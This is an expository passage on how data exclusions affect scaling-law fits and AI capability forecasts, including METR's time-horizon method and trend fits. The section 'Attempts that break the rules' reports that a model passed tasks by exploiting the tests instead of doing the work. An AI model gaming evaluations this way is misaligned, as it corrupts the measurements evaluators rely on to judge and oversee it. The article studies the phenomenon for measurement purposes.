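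Later studies have repeated this analysis. *Predict before you train* (2026) does so for particle physics models, and *InfoLaw* (2026) does so for language models trained on mixtures of data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tests a law for repeated data.

| Study | Runs in the fit | Held-out runs | Error in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | 5 runs, up to 0.41 billion parameters | 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters | 0.7% for each |
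| *Predict before you train* | 136 combinations of size and budget, below 10^19 FLOP | 5 models, up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |
| *InfoLaw* | Models below 1.5 billion parameters | New data mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters | 0.15% on average, 0.96% at most |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | Models of 14 and 30 million parameters | 60 to 600 million parameters | About 8% typically |

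An 8 percent error is large, because doubling the training tokens for a 400-million-parameter model lowered the loss by only about 4 percent in Gadre and colleagues' data. The last study nevertheless describes its law as transferring cleanly to larger models.

Small percentage errors in the loss can be misleading too, because most of the loss is the floor E. Under the 240-run Chinchilla fit, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.18, of which only 0.36 is above the floor. An error of 0.7 percent in the loss is 4 percent of the part above the floor, equivalent to a change of about a fifth in compute. An error of 4 percent in the loss is equivalent to a factor of 3.4 in compute.

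An accurate loss forecast is also weak evidence about how to split compute between model size and training data, because the wrong split in the five-run example raised the loss by only one-fifth of the error in Gadre and colleagues' predictions. Testing the split requires training models of several sizes at one large held-out compute budget and comparing the size that gives the lowest loss with the forecast.

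The choice of which runs to hold out also matters. *Skaling* uses three test sets: the three largest model sizes, from 4.5 to 6.4 billion parameters; the three longest training lengths for each remaining size; and seven runs well beyond the rest in both size and training length. An error in the model-size term shows up mainly in the first set, and an error in the data term mainly in the second. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) divides the 245 Chinchilla runs by size alone, fitting the 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicting the other 24. One of those 24 has a loss above 3.15, which implies very little training data for so large a model. It is probably one of the five outliers, which raises the question of whether to exclude it from the test set too.

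Zhao and Ren recommend repeating runs with different random starting points and checking whether the held-out errors follow a trend, because errors that grow steadily with scale suggest that the slope or the floor is changing. Both help, but the held-out test checks the extrapolation only as far as the held-out runs. A factor of 300 is about 2.5 orders of magnitude, whereas the largest Approach 2 budget in the Chinchilla study is 4.5 orders below 10^26 FLOP.

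### What raised accuracy across 1,000 fitted laws

Choshen and colleagues applied the same kind of test to models that other teams had trained. They collected training records for 485 models from more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT and GPT-3, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family they set aside the largest model, fitted the Chinchilla law to a selection of the smaller ones, and measured the law's average percentage error on the largest model's later checkpoints.

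Their best error was typically 4 percent. They consider this close to the lowest error possible, since training the same model again from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5 percent. For comparison, assuming that the large model would do no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18 percent.

Several choices made the forecasts more accurate:

- **Using intermediate checkpoints.** Fits to whole training curves did much better than fits to the end of training alone.
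- **Dropping the start of training.** For some families, including OPT and Pythia, removing the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. Removing fewer tokens gave noisier results, and removing more made little difference.
- **Training more models.** Choshen and colleagues call five models a safe bet, and more make the forecast less dependent on any one of them. They advise varying the size each time instead of repeating one size with different random starts.
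- **Training larger models.** This usually helped, but not always. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough for an error below 10 percent.

The advice on checkpoints conflicts with Li and colleagues' mixed results, partly because the two teams measured different things. Li and colleagues measured how closely the fitted constants agreed, while Choshen and colleagues measured the error on a larger model. The error on a larger model is more relevant to forecasting loss, although it is of little help in finding the best split.

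The team also tried fixing the model-size constants, A and α, at values from an earlier study, so that one model from a new family could be enough to make predictions. For the open OLMo models, predictions for the 7-billion-parameter model from 1-billion-parameter checkpoints were accurate to within 1 percent. For OPT, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37, 25 and 15 percent when based on models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Borrowing constants is therefore risky without at least one larger run to check them.

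Choshen and colleagues had an error of 4 percent, much worse than the 0.7 percent of Gadre and colleagues. Gadre and colleagues trained every model with one recipe and selected small models that followed a trend, while Choshen and colleagues used published models as they found them, including families with faulty runs. Choshen's result is a better guide for someone working from public data, and Gadre's is better for a laboratory that controls its own experiments.

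### Why the ordinary bootstrap is too narrow

The ordinary bootstrap draws runs at random as if each were independent. Suppose each run's error has one part, with standard deviation τ, that all runs of a size share, and another, with standard deviation σ, that is its own. With G sizes and m runs of each, the variance of the average error is

τ²/G + σ²/(G·m)

The ordinary bootstrap estimates roughly (τ² + σ²)/(G·m) instead. With G = 10 sizes, m = 24 runs of each and τ = σ, the true variance is 12.5 times as large, and the bootstrap interval is about 3.5 times too narrow. The problem is worst for A and α, which depend on comparing sizes, and smaller for the data constants B and β, because comparing runs of the same size largely cancels the shared error.

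Resampling whole model sizes, with all their runs, accounts for the error that runs of the same size share, but it works poorly when there are few sizes. With nine sizes, 35 percent of the resamples omit the largest, so their forecasts extrapolate further.

Lovelace and colleagues resampled within sizes in their study of repeated data:

1. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the runs without repetition and fixed its five constants.
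2. Within each model size, they drew runs at random with replacement.
3. They refitted the penalty for repetition from the full grid of starting points.
4. They repeated this 250 times and reported 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which equals the standard deviation for normally distributed results but is less sensitive to a few wild refits.

Resampling runs within each model size gave P = 0.0231 with an uncertainty of 0.0020 for the penalty with one constant. This method keeps every size in every resample, which suits a grid where the larger models have fewer training lengths. But each resample also keeps the error shared by runs of the same size, so the uncertainty reflects only variation within sizes. Resampling whole sizes would not give a stable answer either, because the runs with repeated data cover only five sizes.

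Fixing the five base constants leaves out another source of uncertainty. In the same study, refitting those constants on the data from Muennighoff and colleagues raised the one that limits the benefit of extra parameters from 5.3, its value in the earlier law, to 3,294, which effectively removed the limit. A bootstrap with the base law fixed would have given a narrow range around one value or the other. Refitting all the constants in each resample would include this uncertainty.

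Lovelace and colleagues also show why the bootstrap should record predictions as well as constants. They gave no uncertainty for P because the four constants in their penalty compensate for one another so strongly. But the penalty itself was well determined, at 0.135 ± 0.014 for a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens.

Resampling cannot correct for a law with the wrong form. Each resample gives a slightly different version of the same wrong curve, and adding runs narrows the interval around the wrong forecast. In a test on Pythia models, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* found that a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low at 12 billion parameters. Adding a floor reduced the average error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22 to 6 percent for the standard Pythia models and from 22 to 10 percent for those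 trained on text without duplicates. Fitting rival laws or holding out large runs can reveal such an error.

### What 10, 50 and 240 runs can support

Li and colleagues found that scaling studies used between four and several hundred data points per law, and that most of those reporting the number used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. There was also no agreement on how far a law can extrapolate.

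The table estimates how precise the results would be with different numbers of runs covering the same range as the recovered Chinchilla runs. It scales the standard errors of the 240-run fit in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. The last column gives an 80 percent range for the best number of tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP, extrapolated from 10^20 FLOP and centred on that fit's forecast of 16.

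| Runs | Runs beyond the five constants | Standard error of a | Standard error of E | Range for the best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.088 | 0.15 | 0.7 to 360 |
| 50 | 45 | 0.039 | 0.07 | 4 to 64 |
| 240 | 235 | 0.018 | 0.03 | 8.5 to 30 |

These ranges are optimistic, because they ignore errors that runs share, errors in the law and uncertainty at 10^20 FLOP.

Ten runs barely constrain the best split at a much larger budget. The standard error of E is nearly as large as the 0.16 by which Chinchilla's loss could still fall. The checks are also weak, because the average leverage of a run is the number of constants divided by the number of runs, which here is one half. About 15 percent of bootstrap resamples contain at most five different runs, which a law with five constants can fit almost exactly.

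Ten runs can still support a forecast of the loss if the analyst reduces the number of free constants. Gadre and colleagues did this by setting α equal to β, which left one run to spare. Choshen and colleagues found that three combinations of the five constants explained 99.49 percent of the variation in the constants across their fitted laws, so the full law may have more free constants than it needs. With so few spare runs, only larger held-out runs can show whether the restriction is sound.

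Fifty runs cover ten model sizes with five training lengths each, so an analyst can remove any one size and still have 45 runs. A study with 50 runs can distinguish Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 from 0.50, but not 0.46 from 0.51. With 240 runs, the difference between 0.46 and 0.51 is nearly three standard errors, and the choice of runs and scaling law becomes the larger source of uncertainty, as the five Chinchilla outliers showed.

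## Forecasts of AI capability built on fitted trends

Companies and governments mostly want to know when AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work, such as running a long research project without supervision, rather than what loss a model will reach. To forecast this, analysts can fit one curve to project how much compute future training runs will use, then use a scaling law to convert that compute into a loss and another fitted curve to convert the loss into a test score. They then judge what the score implies about the work in question. Analysts can exclude data from each of these fits. Many forecasts skip the intermediate steps and extend a trend through the measured abilities of released models, where analysts still have to choose which data to exclude but have far fewer points.

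### Compute and loss

One early outlier can change a projection of training compute for years ahead. In a made-up record of the largest training run in each of eight years, compute grows 4.5-fold a year, except that the second year's run used ten times the compute the trend predicts. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all eight runs gives growth of 3.9-fold a year. Dropping the second year brings the estimate back to 4.5-fold. Five years after the last run, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4, or about seven months of growth at the faster rate.

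An analyst can exclude an unusual run by a rule about the type of system if that run trained a game-playing system and the others trained language models. Dropping it only because it lies above the trend line amounts to choosing the growth rate.

An error of this size in the compute budget has little effect on the predicted loss. Under the 240-run Chinchilla fit, dividing a budget of 10^26 FLOP by 2.4 raises the lowest achievable loss by only about 0.01. By comparison, dropping the five high-loss Chinchilla runs changed the loss forecast at that budget by 0.05.

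### Loss and task scores

Forecasters usually predict task scores from the loss, because models that reach the same loss tend to get similar scores, even if they differ in size and training length. Lourie and colleagues (2026) call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. It holds across changes in scale, network design and tokenizer, but only if the training data stay the same.

The usual curve is

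y = a·e^(c·x) + b

where y is the task score, x is the loss on a set of validation text, and a, b and c are fitted. With c = 1, the score is a straight line in perplexity. Suppose accuracy falls by 5 percentage points for each unit of perplexity. The loss forecasts of 1.88 and 1.93, without and with the five Chinchilla runs, correspond to perplexities of 6.55 and 6.89, so the accuracy forecasts differ by 1.7 points. Now suppose that accuracy instead follows an S-shaped curve that climbs from 20 to 80 percent while the loss falls by 0.1. The same gap in loss can then separate a forecast of 33 percent from one of 67 percent.

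The shape of the curve therefore matters a great deal. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorted the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models by how the score changed with loss. Scores on only 18 tasks (39 percent) improved smoothly enough for the formula to fit closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, reversed direction, followed a noisy trend, showed no trend, or jumped along an S-shaped curve.

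The paper gives no numerical cut-off for these categories, so the 39 percent depends partly on judgement. Moving five borderline tasks in either direction would give 28 or 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, half of the tasks would lack a dependable forecast.

Gadre and colleagues accurately predicted an average error rate over 17 tasks, fewer than half of the 46 they tested. Averaging smooths out irregular results on individual tasks. Leaving out tasks on which small models show no trend is reasonable for forecasting the average, but the abilities that worry safety researchers may be among those that appear suddenly at larger scale.

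Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared the results with 200 checkpoints that another team, Magnusson and colleagues, had released. These came from models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on five different text collections. The two teams had ten tasks in common, and the trends on three of them looked clearly different:

- **CommonsenseQA.** The score followed a clean curve in the second team's results but changed direction in those of Gadre and colleagues, who had used fewer answer choices per question.
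- **BoolQ.** The second team's models showed no trend, because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend appeared in the wider range of Gadre and colleagues.
- **MMLU.** Scores rose in both sets, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed.

BoolQ is the example that most resembles excluding runs. An analyst who kept only the runs from the wider set that fall in the narrow range of losses would probably conclude that the task doesn't scale.

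The choice of validation text had an even stronger effect in one comparison. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a question-answering test, when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models did better, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same in both cases.

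The paper leaves out SIQA, a test of social reasoning, because an early version of the testing software contained wrong answers to the test's questions. This exclusion is easy to defend because anyone can check the answer key without looking at the trend.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known forecasts fitted to released models come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. A 50 percent horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes.

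The estimate has three steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes:

1. Professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own tests of the task.
2. The model attempts every task several times, and software scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.
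3. METR fits a curve to the success rates and reads off the task length at which it crosses 50 percent.

The curve, as METR (2026) set it out in a March analysis of its own modelling choices, is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon follows from the same two constants:

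h₈₀ = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. These horizons imply β ≈ 0.59, which gives a fitted chance of success of 91 percent on a 15-minute task and 40 percent on a 24-hour task. The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve for long tasks.

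With so few long tasks, the short ones strongly affect the slope. METR showed this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this improved its performance, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real results included a few failures on easy tasks, which are very unlikely under the formula, so the fit had flattened the whole curve to accommodate them. A flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. The altered results allowed a steeper curve and nearly doubled the 80 percent horizon, to over two hours.

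A penalty term that METR had included by mistake also flattened the curves. Removing it in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

### Attempts that break the rules

METR also has to decide what to do when a model passes a task by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. Its standard rule counts such an attempt as a failure. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave METR before release, the rule determined the result. METR (2026) reported in June that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. The detected rate was higher than for any public model that METR had evaluated, and R&D World lists the three estimates:

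| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

Dropping the attempts assumes that cheating is unrelated to task difficulty. It also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which left very little support for the upper end of the curve. The confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the attempts as failures keeps every task, but understates the model's ability if it could have completed some of the tasks without cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

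The gap between 11.3 and 71 hours is 2.65 doublings, or almost a year of progress if horizons double every 131 days, one of METR's published rates. This is the clearest documented case in which excluding data changed a capability estimate, and the excluded data were single attempts by one model.

### Tasks left in or out

METR's current public method, Time Horizon 1.1, uses 228 tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It has also tested one exclusion that matters a lot.

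About 15 percent of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. For most models, leaving them out changes the 50 percent horizon by 5 to 10 percent. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5, the previous version, succeeded 0 to 50 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86 to 100 percent of the time.

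Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Like the five Chinchilla runs, those tasks lie at the end of the range, and a reasonable rule fixed in advance would also have removed them.

Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. Tasks whose length METR overestimated are over-represented among the very long ones, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One attempt to correct for this reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36 percent, though METR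 could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60 percent.

Excluding failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful ones, so its times come from people who did well, just as a cut-off on high losses keeps the lucky runs. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

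### Which models set the trend

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only the models that had the longest horizon when they came out. The doubling time is the number of days the fitted horizon takes to double. In the original version, 17 of 33 measured models qualified. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of only 14 models, of which 11 qualified. It left out models that were no longer available, that needed major changes to the testing software, or that had been far from the frontier.

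The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Faults such as confusing instructions or scoring errors prompted some of the changes to existing tasks. The table gives the doubling time for each set of tasks and for three starting years.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
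| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The trends in the first row agree partly because they share data. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trends use the same old estimates at the early end, where points have the most leverage on the fit.

In the second row, the change comes from both ends of the line. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent. A line through only the first GPT-4 (March 2023) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has a doubling time of 172 days with the original estimates and 151 with the new ones. New estimates for two unchanged models therefore account for a large part of the shift.

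METR's confidence intervals for the second row, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap. But the difference between the two trends is less likely to be due to chance than the overlap suggests, because each interval reflects the variation expected if all the tasks were replaced, and the two sets share 155 tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

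The starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the set of tasks does, and analysts have disagreed about whether progress has sped up. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Single-year windows contain only a handful of record-setting models, so one unusual release can change the estimate substantially.

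Measures other than time horizons give some support for an acceleration. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A change of slope is hard to detect with so little early data, so this result is weak evidence against an acceleration.

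### Three doubling times from one starting point

Suppose a forecaster starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in early February 2026 and asks when horizons will reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). The month is 3.8 doublings away and the year is 7.4.

| Doubling time | Trend since | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 |
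| 131 days | 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days | 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |

METR published all three doubling times on the same day, and they differ only in the starting year of the fit. The slowest and fastest differ by 107 days per doubling, so their forecasts are 13 months apart for a working month and 26 months apart for a working year. An error in the forecast's starting point instead shifts every date on a given trend by the same amount. Starting from the 7.2 hours that Opus 4.6 reached on the private tasks makes every date about 145 days later on the slowest trend and 66 days later on the fastest.

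Opus 4.6 is a small held-out test of the three trends. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours) in November 2025. Extending the trends from there to the release of Opus 4.6 gives 6.9, 7.8 and 9.4 hours, and METR measured 12. All three forecasts were below that measurement but within its 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result cannot show which trend is right.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the long-run trend implied a record horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

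The measurements have since become less useful for checking any trend. METR has warned since May 2026 that its task suite gives unreliable horizons above 16 hours. The three trends predicted horizons of 20, 25 and 36 hours for the end of June, and all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and over 270 hours) fall outside that range.

### Critics and METR's replies

Critics have challenged the horizon estimates, the shape of the trend and its relevance to real work. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the horizons mostly supports the trend. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, just as a constant factor in the parameter counts did not change the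 Chinchilla exponent.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope, though only modestly so far. The line from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 covers 7.7 doublings. Cutting the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent removes 0.74 doublings and lengthens the doubling time from 138 to 152 days. One such error would arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the times for long tasks too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

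*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The paper instead estimates the shape of that relationship from the data, using all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper's estimates also predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's model in which all systems share one slope.

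They do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result affects how to interpret it. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so about three of the 7.7 doublings up to Opus 4.6 took place on the flat stretch. Forecasts that start in 2023 or 2024 use those easy doublings to predict harder ones. But the flat stretch cannot explain the recent speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond it in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and from there to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled about every 97 days.

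METR had acknowledged some of these problems. In January, METR (2026) noted that its two-constant curve cannot fit the top and bottom of the success rates separately, so better performance on hard tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon. It said a more flexible curve would be preferable but that it had not adopted one, partly because it wanted its methods to be easy to understand. In its March analysis, most alternative curves lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models, but the horizons stayed within the published intervals. A version with one shared slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

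The shape of the trend is harder to settle. A LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves fit past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The exponential curve had a doubling time of 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's 131 days, so the differences between the forecasts come entirely from the choice of formula.

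METR says on its website that an exponential fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about its ceiling. That uncertainty is a good reason not to forecast from a fitted ceiling, but the exponential could still be wrong over the next five doublings, since several curves that bend later would look the same so far.

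Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's horizons do not match real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published on the tasks their own staff give to AI systems, Naam calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, an extrapolation of METR's horizons is 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The comparison relies on converting Epoch AI's index of general capability to METR's scale, which may account for some of the gap.

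METR concedes much of the point about levels. It acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and cleaner than most real work and that its task times are for people with little background on the project, and it expects horizons in different fields to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations had implied. If the slowdown continues, the extrapolated rate would be wrong as well as the level.

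A suite that software can score automatically leaves out work whose success is a matter of judgement, a large exclusion that no list of dropped tasks would show. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend fitted only to automatically scored tasks therefore describes the kind of work on which AI systems have improved fastest.

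### A safety threshold that compares two rates

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, now uses a growth rate to define its threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Overall progress must be at, or about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must plausibly be the cause.

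Whether progress meets such a threshold depends on the window that defines the earlier rate. METR's doubling times illustrate this, though Anthropic's rule does not refer to them. Progress since 2024, at 89 days per doubling, meets the threshold when compared with the trend since 2019 (2.2 times as fast) but not when compared with the trend since 2023 (1.5 times as fast).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the question using internal evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated progress at about twice the historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Based on this assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect AI to surpass a company's entire human research staff sometime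 in 2027. The most bullish of them had earlier given a 50 percent chance of this before 2029.

The range includes values well below the threshold, and outsiders cannot redo any of the fits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The gap between what the analysts saw and what others can check is much larger here than for the Chinchilla data, where readers could recover 245 runs from a plot.

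### Why released models are not a designed experiment

In a laboratory study, researchers choose the model sizes and training lengths, so they can widen a narrow range or repeat a suspicious run. But METR can only test the models that companies release. If the first GPT-4 looks like an outlier, METR cannot check it against a repeat run from March 2023.

Developers also limit the evidence by withdrawing models, which left METR unable to test some older ones when it revised its tasks. METR's limited capacity leaves other gaps, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were missing from its published list when it was last updated in May. METR tends to prioritize models that matter for assessing risk, so these gaps are not random.

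The trend since 2023 is also fitted to few points. It includes at most 11 record-setting models, about as many as the ten runs that could barely constrain the Chinchilla exponent, though a straight line is easier to constrain because it has two constants instead of five. The hundreds of tasks and thousands of attempts behind each horizon make each point more precise, but they add no models to the trend, so the slope is not much better determined.

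The rule for choosing models also adds bias, because it selects models with record measured horizons and so favours those whose measurements came out too high. If two equally capable models appear together, the higher measurement is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the truth, as with picking the better of two training runs. If the 95 percent interval is a factor of two either way, that is an overestimate of about 22 percent. The true figure is lower because both models are tested on the same tasks and share much of the error. A constant bias would not affect the slope, but more companies now release strong models each year than in 2020, so the bias has probably grown and made the trend look slightly too steep.

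A scaling law holds the training method fixed and varies the scale, whereas the models in METR's trend differ in size, data, training method and the software that lets them use tools. When METR moved to new testing software, its time-horizon estimate on the original tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes for GPT-4o and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the uncertainty intervals were wide.

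The release date on the horizontal axis stands in for all of these changes. A laboratory can extrapolate in compute because it decides how much compute to use, but a trend in time continues only if whatever drove it continues. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the date is not used to estimate any horizon. The straight line is therefore a pattern in the results and does not come from a model of progress.

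## What a scaling-law study should report

Readers can judge an exclusion only if the researchers publish enough for someone else to put the excluded runs back and refit, and few do. Li and colleagues counted how many of the 51 papers they surveyed gave the details needed to repeat the fit.

| What the paper contains | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training set-up | 40 |
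| Definitions of the law's variables | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Metric scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Almost nine in ten papers in the survey report a fitted law, but only a third include the results behind it, and 16 include both the results and the analysis code. Fifteen papers do not explain how they counted parameters or compute, a choice that accounts for at least two fifths of the gap between the Kaplan and Hoffmann teams' exponents. Twenty-five papers validate their law in some way, mostly by extrapolating it to larger models and checking whether it holds.

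### A checklist with one question about exclusions

Li and colleagues wrote a four-part checklist to improve reporting. For the form of the law, researchers using it report the equation, its variables and constants, the reasoning behind it and any assumption about how the variables interact. For training, they report the number and sizes of their models, the amount and source of the text, whether any of it was repeated, how they counted parameters and compute, and whether settings such as the learning rate change with scale. For data collection, they report the checkpoints they evaluated, the metric, the test data and any smoothing of the results. For fitting, they report the objective, the optimiser with its settings and starting points, the data points used and the evidence that the law is correct.

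Exclusions come up once, in a question about whether the fit used every data point. A team could fully answer it with "We dropped five outliers," but readers still wouldn't know which runs those were, why the team dropped them, whether it decided before or after seeing the losses, or how including them would change the fit.

In the example that Li and colleagues filled in themselves, they answer that they generally dropped no outliers but fitted some subsets, such as models trained at learning rates of 0.0001 or 0.0004. Elsewhere in the paper, the subsets have learning rates of 0.001 and 0.004, and a reader needs the individual runs to find out which is right. Li and colleagues also say that they did not check whether their laws were correct beyond comparing them with published ones.

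They avoided strict rules because no known procedure guarantees a good fit. That is a sound reason not to prescribe how to fit a law, but researchers can report which runs they excluded even if they don't know whether excluding them was correct.

### A fuller standard

The eight items below extend the checklist. Each cites the published work behind it, and "proposal" marks anything that goes beyond published advice.

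1. **A table of every run, with a reason beside each excluded one.** Czech and colleagues come close. They plot the runs they removed with a different marker for each reason, and count the runs and budgets lost at each step of their filter. Missing runs belong in the table too. Kricheli and colleagues disclosed that a repeat of their experiment at lower numerical precision lacked 4 of 120 training runs and 14 of 42 held-out runs. The full table is a proposal.
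2. **The exclusion rule and when the team fixed it.** Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for engineering and computer science students, advises choosing the test conditions before looking at any results and reporting all of them, including the unfavourable ones. Applying this to runs, and dating the rule, are proposals.
3. **The forecast with and without the excluded runs.** Besiroglu and colleagues published both sets of constants. Giving both forecasts at a named compute budget is a proposal.
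4. **The constants at full precision, with their units and covariance.** Besiroglu and colleagues showed how much damage rounding can do. Printing the covariance matrix is a proposal.
5. **Evidence that the fit converged.** Li and colleagues ask for the optimiser's settings and starting points. The proposal is to add the constants found after multiplying the objective by 1,000 and restarting, the share of starting points that reached the best fit, and any constant that ended at the edge of its allowed range.
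6. **The range of N, D and D/N.** Li and colleagues ask for model sizes and token counts, and Kricheli and colleagues supply a test for the spread of ratios. Giving the ranges both before and after exclusions is a proposal.
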